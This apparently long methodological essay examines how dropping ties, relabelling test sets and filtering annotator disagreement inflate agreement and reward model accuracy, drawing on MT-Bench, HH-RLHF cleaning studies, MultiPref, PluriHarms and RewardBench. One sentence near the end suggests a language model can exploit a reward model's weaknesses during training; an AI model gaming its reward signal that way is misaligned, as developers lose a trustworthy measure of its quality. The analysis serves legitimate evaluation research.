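| Judges compared | With ties | Without ties | Corrected, with ties | Corrected, without ties |
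|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 63% of 721 | 81% of 479 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% of 1,343 | 85% of 859 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

Excluding ties raises agreement between people by 18 points, and a sizeable rise remains after the correction. People also often disagreed about what counts as a tie. In the 242 cases where at least one of two people called a tie, both did so about 27% of the time.

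The abstract reports that GPT-4 achieves over 80% agreement with people, the same level as people achieve with one another. Both figures exceed 80% only when ties are excluded, which removes about a third of the votes. With ties included, the two figures are still close, but both are well below 80%. The main text gives the figures and vote counts with and without ties, so readers can check how much the exclusion matters.

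#### When a judge's inconsistency counts as a tie

The researchers showed each pair to the automated judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if its choice changed. Dropping ties therefore removes close comparisons and also cases where the order of the answers influenced the judge, which is one of its known faults.

The effect is visible in about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed chatbots:

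| Automated judge | Agreement with users, ties included | Agreement without ties | Votes kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 64% | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54% | 83% | 51% |
| Claude | 53% | 84% | 48% |

GPT-4 leads the other two judges by at least 10 points when ties count, but by only three or four when they do not. In the third column, each judge is also scored on a different set of comparisons, because its own inconsistent choices help decide which ones remain. In a separate test with very similar answers, GPT-4 made the same choice in both orders 65.0% of the time, compared with 46.2% for GPT-3.5 and 23.8% for Claude. The researchers point out that GPT-4 gave far more usable verdicts, which the figures without ties do not show.

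#### Easy comparisons that remain

Comparisons still vary in difficulty after ties are removed. The answers in MT-Bench came from six language models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which was not trained as a chatbot. Among decisive votes, GPT-4 agreed with people about 70% of the time when the two models being compared had similar win rates, and nearly 100% of the time for the most unequal pairs. Adding another weak model would therefore have raised average agreement, even with the same people and the same judge.

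### The same practice in 2026

Researchers still use agreement calculated without ties, and some use MT-Bench's 81% as a standard for other data. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) describes a system that writes supportive replies to Reddit users who describe emotional difficulties, drawing on the users' earlier posts. Three language models compared its replies with those of rival systems. Pairs of judges agreed on 66% to 76% of comparisons with ties included, and on 82% to 91% of those where neither judge recorded a tie.

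The main text reports the higher range and describes it as above the 81% agreement between people in MT-Bench. An appendix gives both ranges. For agreement between GPT-4o mini and human experts, the main text gives both figures, 64% with ties and 74% without. It describes the first as matching MT-Bench's 63% and the second as falling short of 81%.

As with MT-Bench, the rule may remove inconsistent verdicts as well as close comparisons. Each judge saw each comparison six times, three times in each order. Fewer than 1% of individual verdicts were ties, so most of the ties presumably came from combining conflicting verdicts.

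The 81% is also a poor standard for these data. It came from general questions and six chatbots of very different quality, while every comparison in Han and colleagues' study had a MindTailor reply on one side. On average, each judge preferred that reply in roughly 77% to 79% of comparisons. Two judges who independently picked it that often would agree about two thirds of the time by chance, compared with half the time in MT-Bench. A better standard would be how often Han and colleagues' experts agreed with one another on the same pairs of replies.

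### Cleaned test sets

Some researchers change the labels in a test set as well as dropping comparisons. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 judge each comparison in the HH-RLHF dataset four times. They kept comparisons where at least three of the four judgements pointed to the same answer, whether or not it was the answer that the original annotator had chosen. They called the result CHH-RLHF. In the main test set of 5,103 comparisons, the cleaning did the following:

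| Result of cleaning | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Original label kept | 3,475 |
| Original label reversed | 1,376 |
| Dropped as "vague" because GPT-4 split 2–2 | 175 |
| Dropped as toxic, repetitive or empty | 77 |

Dropping the vague comparisons selects for clarity, but they make up only 3% of this test. If a reward model were right on 80% of the other comparisons and half of the vague ones, dropping the vague ones would raise its accuracy by about one point. Reversing labels can have a much larger effect. A reward model that reproduced every original human choice would score only 71.6% on the cleaned set.

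The best model that Liu and colleagues tested, Starling-34B, scored 80.2%. This score measures how often the model agrees with GPT-4, and it might have been quite different under the human annotators' labels. The new labels are an improvement where GPT-4 caught real mistakes, but they replace one opinion with another where they reflect different values from the annotators'. On the harmlessness test, the cleaning also removed 903 of 2,307 comparisons as toxic and another 120 for other reasons, so the reported accuracy covers only 56% of the original test.

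In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) cleaned the same dataset with a committee of eight existing reward models. They reversed the human label in the 7.1% of the dataset where all eight contradicted it, and removed harmlessness comparisons where only one to three agreed with it, about 8% of the total. A model trained on the original data was 72% accurate on the original test set, while one trained on the cleaned data, called HH-Clean, was 83% accurate on the cleaned test set.

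Both the model and the test changed, and the new test alone could account for much of the 11-point rise. Suppose a fixed model is 72% accurate on the original test, agrees with the committee on 80% of the comparisons whose labels are reversed, and matches the human label on 40% of those removed. If the test set has the same proportions as the whole dataset, the model's accuracy after cleaning would be about 79.5%, with no retraining. If it always agreed with the committee on the reversed comparisons and matched the human label on a third of the removed ones, its accuracy would reach 83%.

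Yeh and colleagues have other evidence that the cleaning helped. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4o rated answers from the model trained on cleaned data at least as good as those from the original model 77% of the time. That result doesn't depend on the cleaned labels in the test set, so it supports the method better than the rise in accuracy does. To measure the effect on accuracy, they could score both trained models on both test sets.

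### When removing votes is legitimate

Excluding comparisons is not always misleading. A reward model almost never gives two answers exactly the same score, so when a person calls a tie, the model has no correct choice to match. Accuracy on decisive votes is still meaningful because it measures how often the model picks the answer people prefer, when they prefer one. But readers also need to know how often people have a preference. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ties made up 18% of the usable judgements, so even a perfect accuracy figure for decisive votes would cover only 82% of them.

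Removing careless votes can also make a figure more accurate, because mistaken labels lower the score of a good reward model. Yeh and colleagues had three people re-examine a sample of 40 comparisons in which all eight reward models disagreed with the original label. Where the new majority also disagreed with it, 64% of the original labels were plain mistakes. In one example from the study, a user liked the idea of board games for a date and asked for other activities, but the original annotator chose an answer that suggested board games again over one that suggested dancing, hiking and cooking together.

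The other 36% had different causes. Some questions were matters of taste, some annotators used different standards, and sometimes both answers were harmful or wrong. The cleaning method reverses those labels too. Yeh and colleagues suggest letting annotators mark both answers as bad, which would separate out many of these cases before anyone has to guess the reason for a disagreement.

The safest reasons for removing a vote don't depend on whether it matches other votes. Failing an attention test is evidence that an annotator was careless, although researchers should still check that the exclusions don't fall mainly on hard comparisons. Disagreement with other annotators is weaker evidence, because careful people also disagree when a comparison is close.

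Han and colleagues used disagreement to decide which ratings to revise. Five experts with graduate training in psychology had rated MindTailor's replies, and their initial agreement was low. The researchers wrote clearer scoring instructions, selected the 40% of samples with the most varied scores, and generally asked experts whose scores on these were more than a point from the median to rate them again. The clearer instructions may well have helped, but agreement would probably have risen even with the old ones, because an unusually high or low score tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

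The study reports a final reliability of 0.645 for the average of the five experts' scores. If all five rated every sample, the corresponding value for a single expert is about 0.27. The study does not give the first-round figure, so readers cannot tell how much agreement rose. Having the experts also re-rate a random set of samples would have helped show how much of that rise came from the instructions.

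Whenever a study excludes comparisons, readers need to know the rule, how many comparisons it removed, and the result with those comparisons included. The MT-Bench paper reports all three for ties. For a cleaned test set, readers also need to know who supplied the new labels and how the same model scores before and after cleaning.

A baseline has to be calculated on the same comparisons as the accuracy it is set against. In an appendix, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy was 58.1% on all 291 comparisons and 60.2% on the 226 where it made the same choice in both orders, an apparent gain of two points. But the accuracy of always picking the more popular version fell from 55.0% to 51.8% on the smaller set, so GPT-5.2's lead over that baseline grew from about three points to more than eight. Without the second baseline, readers would have underestimated the difference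 in its performance between the two sets.

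## The case that disagreement holds information about values

A split vote can show that people want different things. If half of a population wants a chatbot to refuse a request and the other half wants it to comply, dropping that comparison removes a real conflict from the data. A high score on the remaining comparisons may then show only that the reward model has learned the preferences that people share.

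Suppose a test has 700 clear comparisons and 300 on which annotators split into two equal camps that prefer opposite answers. On the contested comparisons, one reward model always picks the first camp's answer and another always picks the second's. Both are 90% accurate on the clear comparisons, so both score 90% when the contested ones are filtered out, although they would train very different chatbots. Restoring the contested comparisons lowers both scores to 78%, because each model matches half the votes on them. The scores are still equal, so developers could tell the models apart only by checking which annotators each one matches.

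### Four causes of a split vote

Annotators may split because some of them were careless, because the two answers are nearly equal, because the question is unclear, or because they have different values. Asking the same people again can help to separate these causes:

| Cause | When the same people judge again | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Many change their choice | They also make mistakes on clear comparisons |
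| Near-equal answers | Many change their choice | They do well on clear comparisons |
| Unclear question | Most repeat their choice, if they keep the same reading of the question | The split shrinks when developers reword the question |
| Different values | Most repeat their choice | The split remains when the question is clear |

Disagreement caused by an unclear question is easy to mistake for a difference in values. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) gives the example of annotators who must choose the more "helpful" answer. One may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third practical. Each may answer consistently for years, so repeating the questions would not reveal the misunderstanding. Better instructions would fix it, whereas a real difference in values might call for a chatbot that adapts to its users.

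Annotators' reading patterns give some evidence that disagreement can come from indecision. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found more disagreement among annotators who had gone back and forth between the two answers at least twice. That behavior fits people who find the answers nearly equal better than people with firm values, although someone with firm values may also need to check a long answer twice.

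### Two panels with the same vote

Two large panels could both split 50/50 between answers A and B for different reasons. In the first, everyone is indifferent and chooses at random. In the second, half the people choose A 95% of the time and the other half choose B 95% of the time.

Two people drawn at random from the indifferent panel agree half the time. In the divided panel, two people from the same camp agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or 0.905, and two from opposite camps agree with probability 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 0.095. Both cases are equally likely, so the average is again 0.50. The difference appears only when one person answers twice:

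| Measure | Indifferent panel | Divided panel |
|---|---|---|
| Share choosing A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agreement between two people | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agreement of one person with themselves | 0.50 | 0.905 |

The same reasoning works for any panel. If each person has their own probability of choosing A, and their two choices are independent given that probability, then:

self-agreement − agreement between people = 2 × variance of those probabilities

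The variance is zero in the indifferent panel. In the divided panel, everyone's probability is 0.45 from the average, so the variance is 0.2025 and the difference is 0.405.

Asking ten people twice would usually be enough to tell these two panels apart. The chance that at least eight of them would repeat their choice is 94% in the divided panel and 5% in the indifferent one. Most real comparisons would fall in between and need more votes. Developers should also leave enough time between the two questions, because people who remember their first choice may repeat it.

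Low self-agreement is compatible with different values, since people can hold firm views and still be careless. If everyone in the divided panel guessed on one vote in five, self-agreement would fall to 0.76, while agreement between people would stay at 0.50. A study therefore needs both figures. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, participants repeated 68.0% of their choices, but each judged answers to their own queries, so the study has no matching figure for agreement between people.

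### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied why annotators disagree in two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five annotators each, including the high-disagreement samples that NVIDIA left out of its published version.

The researchers called a comparison diverging if annotators disagreed on the better answer and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. These shares don't measure how many comparisons divide the wider population, because small panels often split by chance. Even if 75% of people preferred the same answer, four annotators would disagree 68% of the time.

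To find the causes, the researchers read samples of diverging comparisons and sorted them into ten categories. A comparison could belong to more than one:

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
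| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the chatbot is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Length was the most common source of disagreement in both datasets. Much of the disagreement a filter removes is therefore about style, which matters to users but is far from what most people mean by "human values". Disagreements about safety and how to refuse were common in MultiPref, which includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. The amount of moral disagreement a filter removes will depend heavily on the prompts.

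Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. That is plausible, but their method can't establish it. They inferred the causes from the text of the answers, and most pairs of answers differ in length or format, so a reader can usually find some reason for a split. None of their ten categories covers careless annotators or near-equal answers. When three of the researchers labelled the same 50 comparisons from each dataset, their alphas were 0.68 and 0.62. They often saw the same causes, then, but they could still have misjudged the annotators' reasons.

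### A close vote can have high stakes

When four annotators split 2–2, the choice between the answers doesn't matter much if all four have only a slight preference. But if all four think their chosen answer is much better, either choice will seriously disappoint half of them.

In 11% of MultiPref comparisons and 15% of those in HelpSteer2, at least one annotator strongly preferred one answer while another strongly preferred the other. Near-equal answers don't explain these cases well, although a careless annotator can also express a strong preference. Averaging the votes hides the difference between mild and strong disagreement, because on a scale from −3 to 3, votes of −1 and 1 average zero, as do votes of −3 and 3. A developer who drops every comparison with an average near zero would discard some of the most important conflicts along with the trivial choices.

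Forcing annotators to choose can also create conflict where none exists. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three participants judged each of the 107 prompts, which covered topics such as religion, language and work. One example is the date of Malaysia's independence. Some people might give 1957, when Malaya became independent, and others 1963, when it joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A forced choice between the two dates could split the vote even if everyone accepted both.

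For 79% of the prompts, at least two of the three answers were each acceptable to two or more participants. Chua and colleagues argue that picking a single winner would discard answers with majority support. But participants accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-supported answer. The result shows that people often find several answers acceptable, but it gives little evidence that groups favoured particular alternatives. Participants' written reasons are better evidence of that. For example, participants accepted one answer about the use of Malay in private companies because it explained the tension between national identity and office practice.

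### How reward models score contested comparisons

A reward model that could detect contested comparisons might give the two answers similar scores. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset and evaluated them on 500 held-out comparisons. They measured how often a comparison with annotators strongly preferring each answer had a smaller score gap than one with high agreement. A model that couldn't distinguish the two kinds of comparison would get 50%.

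They also trained models that predict both an average score for each answer and how widely people's opinions of it vary. These models use the predicted variation as well as the gap to identify contested comparisons. The results for three kinds of model were as follows:

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | Contested pairs identified, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | Contested pairs identified, HelpSteer2 |
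|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score, trained on majority labels | 66.3% | 45.8% | 68.3% | 48.2% |
| One score, trained on all votes | 64.8% | 43.8% | 67.8% | 48.9% |
| Average and variation | 66.4% | 61.5% | 68.4% | 58.2% |

The ordinary reward models did slightly worse than chance at identifying contested comparisons, so their score gaps were at least as large on those comparisons as on ones where people agreed. Two much larger reward models from 2024 did no better, at 49.4% and 40.0% on MultiPref. The models that also predicted variation did better, though still not well. Held-out accuracy did not reflect this improvement, since it was almost the same for these models as for the ordinary ones.

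Given this finding, filters that use a reward model's score gap, such as Lin and colleagues' Preference Difference, may leave many contested comparisons in the data, and so may remove fewer conflicts of values than critics fear. But a large score gap does not guarantee that people agree.

Automated judges had a similar problem. In MultiPref, a language model judge picked a winner in 76.0% of comparisons where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, 73.1% of those with high agreement, and 42.6% of those most annotators had called a tie. The judge could recognise some near-equal answers, but it treated contested comparisons as if they had a clear winner.

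A benchmark that relies on such a judge can penalise a chatbot for a reasonable policy. Zhang and colleagues used one of their models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark built from real user requests. In 21 of them, some chatbots complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. The researchers recommend removing divisive prompts from tests of general ability, so someone can value disagreement and still support selecting test data. Removing these prompts would stop a chatbot's score from depending on how the judge rates refusals, but the score would also not measure how well the chatbot handles them.

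#### Why choices alone are not enough

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, explain mathematically why reward models have trouble with contested comparisons. They describe people's opinions of each answer with a bell curve, which has an average r and a standard deviation s. The probability of choosing A is then:

P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

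Φ converts its input into a probability using the normal distribution. If the gap is 0.25 and the square root is 1, 60% of people choose A, the same share as when the gap is 1 and the square root is 4. The first case could describe two similar answers, and the second a pair on which people's views differ widely. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every average and every standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged, so choices alone can't determine both the averages and the standard deviations.

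Preference strength can supply the missing information. Zhang and colleagues' model treats a difference in opinion below 0.5 as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference and anything larger as a strong preference. These fixed cut-offs give the scores a scale. On MultiPref, this method scored 61.5% at identifying contested comparisons, compared with 54.9% for an earlier training method that ignored ties and strength.

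Fang and colleagues instead add two labels to each answer, one for whether it meets a low standard of quality and one for whether it meets a high standard. With their method, reward models became more accurate on one benchmark, RewardBench. But the labels came from other reward models and language models, so the standard deviations learned with this method are only indirect evidence of how much people disagree.

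They also compared ordinary Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels with ones trained on vote shares, where a 3–1 vote counts as 75% instead of 100%. Training on vote shares led to smaller score gaps. In tests with one language model, majority labels from MultiPref gave higher accuracy on RewardBench (75.9% against 71.7%), but vote shares did better on a second benchmark (59.3% against 57.1%). With HelpSteer3 data, vote shares did slightly better on both benchmarks. Vote shares therefore improved accuracy in three of the four tests, but by only 0.6 to 2.2 points.

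### What different levels of agreement teach

Gooding and Mansoor give more direct evidence that selection changes what a reward model learns. Besides measuring accuracy, where the model trained on the matched mix of agreement levels did best, they compared the scores of all four models with experts' ratings of news summaries from another dataset, SummEval. The table shows the rank correlations, where 1 means that the model and the experts put the summaries in the same order:

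| Training comparisons | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Matched mix | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The matched mix did better than the high-agreement set on coherence and relevance, which experts and non-experts often judge differently. The high-agreement set did much better on consistency, which measures whether a summary matches the facts in the article. A developer who kept only clear comparisons might therefore get a reward model that spots factual errors well but is worse at judging what a summary should include.

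The random sample makes part of this pattern doubtful. Gooding and Mansoor say that its agreement levels were close to those of the matched mix, yet its correlation for consistency was 0.69, compared with 0.35 for the matched mix. Most of that difference must have a cause other than the level of agreement, possibly chance, since they trained only one model on each set. The results for coherence and relevance are more convincing because both mixed sets beat the high-agreement set.

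Among the language models trained with these reward models, the one using the matched mix scored highest on ROUGE, a set of measures of word overlap between a summary and a reference summary. The one using the high-agreement set did not improve on two of the three measures.

The low-agreement set did worst on all four qualities, so disagreement isn't valuable in itself. When people are almost evenly divided, the label records whichever side had more votes, and a reward model trained mainly on such labels can learn little from them. The information is in how the votes split and who voted which way, and a single label records neither. All these results come from one summarisation dataset, and Gooding and Mansoor call for tests on other tasks.

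### People who disagree with themselves

Some annotators may have no preference to record. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people often gave unrelated answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later. Many seemed to have no real opinion either time. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same happens in RLHF, and that developers should check whether annotators have stable preferences before deciding how to combine them.

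They looked for inconsistency in two datasets of ratings. In PRISM, people from many countries rated chatbots' answers, and in PluriHarms, 100 people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers found similar items that the same person had rated and counted a difference of 15 points or more as inconsistent:

| Measure | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
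| Pairs of similar items | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rate per annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |

Some of these differences are reasonable. The PluriHarms figures come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers themselves thought one prompt was more harmful than the other. By the definitions in their appendix, 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they expected. Without those 106, the rate would be about 20%.

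The other three pairs are a fairer test, because both prompts made essentially the same request. In these pairs, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a differently worded version at 0. Differences of more than 30 points were much less common (5.0%) for two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives. Wording clearly affected some people's judgement, although the reactor prompts differed enough that a careful reader might rate them slightly differently.

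In PRISM, 44 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved the same prompt, answer and chatbot. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, 14 a preference formed on the spot, 4 a failure to read or understand the task, and 1 a genuine but unsettled view. Of the 44 cases, 18 were greetings, thanks or similar remarks, 8 were factual questions, and only 4 were about contested values. Random ratings of greetings are weak evidence about whether people have stable views on politics or safety. The researchers examined only inconsistent cases, so we can't use these shares to estimate how common each problem is in the whole dataset.

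The median of 56.4% for PRISM is hard to interpret. It is far above the overall rate of 19.9%, and an appendix counts 43,933 similar pairs at the same cut-off instead of 683. If the larger set includes different answers to the same prompt, as matching on prompts alone would allow, many of its differences may only reflect how good the answers were.

#### What happens when inconsistent annotators are removed

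Ghafouri and colleagues also tested whether inconsistency affects the final judgements. For this, they used a different measure, which compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random sets of prompts:

inconsistency ratio = variance within a theme / average variance in random sets of the same size

People with below-median ratios rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful, on average, than people with above-median ratios. The researchers describe this difference as the effect of filtering out inconsistent annotators, but removing the above-median half would raise the overall average by only half the difference, or about 6.6 points.

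They also report that filtering reversed the majority judgement on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In their simulation, five randomly chosen annotators judged each prompt. Using only people with low ratios reversed 17 judgements, and using only people with high ratios reversed 11. The 18.6% may combine these 28 reversals, which would imply about 150 prompts. If so, removing inconsistent annotators alone reversed about 11%.

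More importantly, the ratio doesn't measure whether people give the same answer twice. Someone who considers one privacy question harmless and another dangerous will have a high ratio, even if they would give the same ratings a year later. People with high ratios were also more permissive on average. Removing them might reduce noise, but it might also exclude people who draw finer distinctions or have a more relaxed view of harm. The paper leaves open whether such filtering would produce a better reward model.

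This study shows that some disagreement isn't about values, but it doesn't show how much. Other results from *PluriHarms* (2026) suggest that much of the disagreement is stable. Predictions tailored to each annotator were significantly more accurate than predictions of the consensus. This would not be possible if the ratings were purely random, although some of the improvement could come from learning which annotators give high ratings to everything.

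### The same people with a different question

*Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) comes closer to the two-panel test. In the study, 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judged 720 pairs of chatbot answers, with two annotators per pair. They rated each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose directly between the two. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

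When the researchers converted each annotator's ratings into choices, the results matched that annotator's direct choices 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a third option. Two different people making direct choices agreed 59% of the time. Only the first figure compares answers across formats, and the change of format may have lowered it. The one-point gap may therefore understate how much more consistent people are with themselves than with others.

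A fairer test would compare one person's ratings with another person's direct choices. The study doesn't give that figure, but its chance-corrected results allow a rough estimate. Kappa was 0.50 between one person's ratings and choices, and 0.38 and 0.40 between two people using the same format. When Dsouza and Kovatchev combined all four judgements on each pair, alpha was 0.40. If alpha is close to the average kappa over all pairs of judgements, kappa between one person's ratings and another's choices would be about 0.31. The difference between 0.50 and 0.31 suggests that the annotators had some stable preferences of their own, or at least their own stable ideas of what "quality" meant.

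The format also affected which comparisons people disagreed on. The researchers called a comparison ambiguous if two annotators' judgements differed by at least three points. The overlap between the two formats' ambiguous comparisons was only 0.25, where 1 means the sets are identical. Dropping the ambiguous comparisons raised kappa for direct choices from 0.43 to 0.72, but a developer who had asked the same people for separate ratings would have dropped a largely different set.

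## Whether accuracy on clear comparisons predicts a better trained model

Developers use reward models to improve language models, so an inflated accuracy figure does less harm if it still helps them choose the right reward model. If leaving out close comparisons added 20 points to every reward model's accuracy, all the figures would be too high, but the ranking would stay the same. Developers would choose badly only if the reward model that scored highest on clear comparisons did not produce the best language model.

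### The cost of an error

When a reward model prefers the worse of two answers, the harm depends on how much worse that answer is:

expected loss = chance of error × gap

Suppose a reward model errs 40% of the time when the gap between two responses is 0.2 and 5% of the time when it is 3. Its expected loss is the error rate times the gap, which is 0.08 for the small gap and 0.15 for the large one. The expected loss is about half as large on the close comparison, even though the model errs there eight times as often.

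The same calculation works for the three groups in the earlier worked example, where the Bradley-Terry formula implies a gap of ln(p / (1 − p)):

| Group | Gap | Chance of error | Share of all errors | Expected loss | Share of total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 2.94 | 0.05 | 8% | 0.15 | 33% |
| Middling | 1.10 | 0.20 | 31% | 0.22 | 49% |
| Close | 0.20 | 0.40 | 62% | 0.08 | 18% |

The close group produces most of the errors but less than a fifth of the loss, so close comparisons are not much of a concern. But testing only on clear comparisons also leaves out the middling group, which accounts for about half of the loss. If a reward model's errors followed the Bradley-Terry curve, the expected loss would peak at a gap of about 1.3, where the model is right 78% of the time.

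### The answers a reward model has to judge

The table is calculated as if all three groups were equally common. But in training and in best-of-N sampling (taking the highest-scored of N answers), a reward model scores answers that come from one language model and are often similar. With the earlier mix of 80% close comparisons and 10% from each of the other groups, the close group would account for 64% of the total loss.

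Similar answers also make a reward model less accurate. Suppose its score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus a random error, and both follow normal distributions. Its accuracy on random pairs is then:

accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(spread of quality / spread of errors) / π

Suppose a reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 1. If a benchmark mixes answers from many language models and the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 2, the reward model's accuracy is 85%. Accuracy falls to 65% if the answers all come from one language model and their quality has a standard deviation of 0.5. In best-of-16 sampling from that language model, the reward model would achieve only 45% of the improvement from perfect selection.

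In this example, however, a reward model with smaller random errors would do better on both sets, so the benchmark would still rank reward models correctly. The ranking can be wrong if errors on clear and close comparisons have different causes. One reward model might catch every obvious mistake but rank good answers by length, while another might miss some obvious mistakes but rank good answers well. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real reward models differ in this way.

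The expected-loss formula also uses an average gap, so large gaps in opposite directions can cancel out, just as opposing votes can in an average vote. If half of users strongly prefer one answer and the rest strongly prefer the other, the formula may give a loss of zero for a choice that badly disappoints half of them.

### Testing reward models against users' votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested whether reward model scores predict what users think of the trained language models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, has two parts:

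- The human preference test uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena on answers from 20 language models. Its accuracy figures leave out ties.
- The correctness test uses 2,555 prompts with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. Each prompt has 32 answers from one language model, and the reward model must prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct.

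They then used nine reward models to train copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For each of 8,000 prompts, the language model wrote 16 answers. The reward model's favourite became the chosen answer, and an answer from a random place in its ranking became the rejected one. After DPO training on these pairs, Chatbot Arena users compared the resulting language models in 12,190 votes:

| Reward model | Accuracy on all pairs | Accuracy on similar answers | Users' score for the trained language model |
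|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 65.8% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 64.6% | 64.3% | 1209 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 60.8% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 58.6% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 60.6% | 60.0% | 1189 |
| Skywork 8B | 62.4% | 62.8% | 1176 |
| Skywork 27B | 56.6% | 55.9% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 61.0% | 59.0% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 57.7% | 1172 |

The original language model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models brought no improvement. On the usual scale for these scores, users would prefer the best of the nine language models to the worst about 56% of the time.

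Accuracy was the best predictor among the human preference measures. Measures of how well a reward model ranked the 20 language models had almost no correlation with the outcome. *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account, suggests that accuracy suits reward models used in training, while rank correlations suit automated judges that compare whole language models. The researchers report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and users' scores. It reached 0.80 when they judged each reward model by its weakest categories, perhaps because a language model can exploit any weakness during training. Scores on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark, correlated negatively with the outcome for these nine reward models.

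The results for similar answers don't settle whether accuracy on close comparisons predicts users' scores. In the table, accuracy on similar answers has a correlation of 0.70 with those scores, compared with 0.71 for accuracy on all pairs. But the nine reward models' average accuracy was less than one point lower on similar answers, so that subset was barely harder than the full set. The paper doesn't define "similar", and two answers can look alike even when one contains a serious mistake. The prompts labelled "hard" don't settle the question either, since average accuracy was 61.3% on both hard and easy prompts.

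With only nine reward models, the correlation of 0.71 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. The correlation falls to 0.28 without the two Athene models, which come from a team that includes several of the benchmark's creators. The study therefore gives modest support to the claim that accuracy on human votes predicts a better language model, but it can't show whether this is due to accuracy on clear comparisons or on close ones.

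The correctness test is closer to real training because each pair comes from a single language model. Average accuracy on it correlates at 0.60 with users' scores. However, the two answers in each pair are not close in quality, because one is right and the other is wrong.

### RewardBench and its harder successor

The original RewardBench, published in 2024, asks a reward model to choose between two answers. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, wanted a harder test because leading reward models had very high scores on the old one. They made four main changes:

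- Each of the 1,865 prompts usually has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%.
- About 70% of the prompts are real users' questions that had not appeared in earlier benchmarks.
- Many wrong answers contain subtle faults, such as a factual error deep in the text or a reply to a slightly different question.
- A new category has several equally good answers, such as the colours of the rainbow. A reward model should score them all above the wrong answers without strongly favouring one of them.

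Reward models scored about 20 points lower on the new benchmark, but that doesn't prove that the individual comparisons were harder. One model's score fell from 83.7% to 68.5%. Each prompt on the new benchmark has three wrong answers, so a model that scores 68.5% could be getting anywhere from 68.5% to 89.5% of the separate comparisons right, ignoring the special scoring for equally good answers. If the model loses to only one wrong answer each time it fails, its accuracy on pairs is 89.5%, which is higher than its earlier score of 83.7%.

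The new items in RewardBench 2 can be harder for reward models without being close calls for people. Malik and colleagues deliberately avoided subjective preferences. They had two language models check the factual questions and discarded the roughly 30% on which the models disagreed. They also left out areas of safety where people dispute how a chatbot should behave. Because the benchmark selects for clear labels, a good result on it is weak evidence of accuracy on comparisons that divide annotators.

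#### Results in best-of-N sampling

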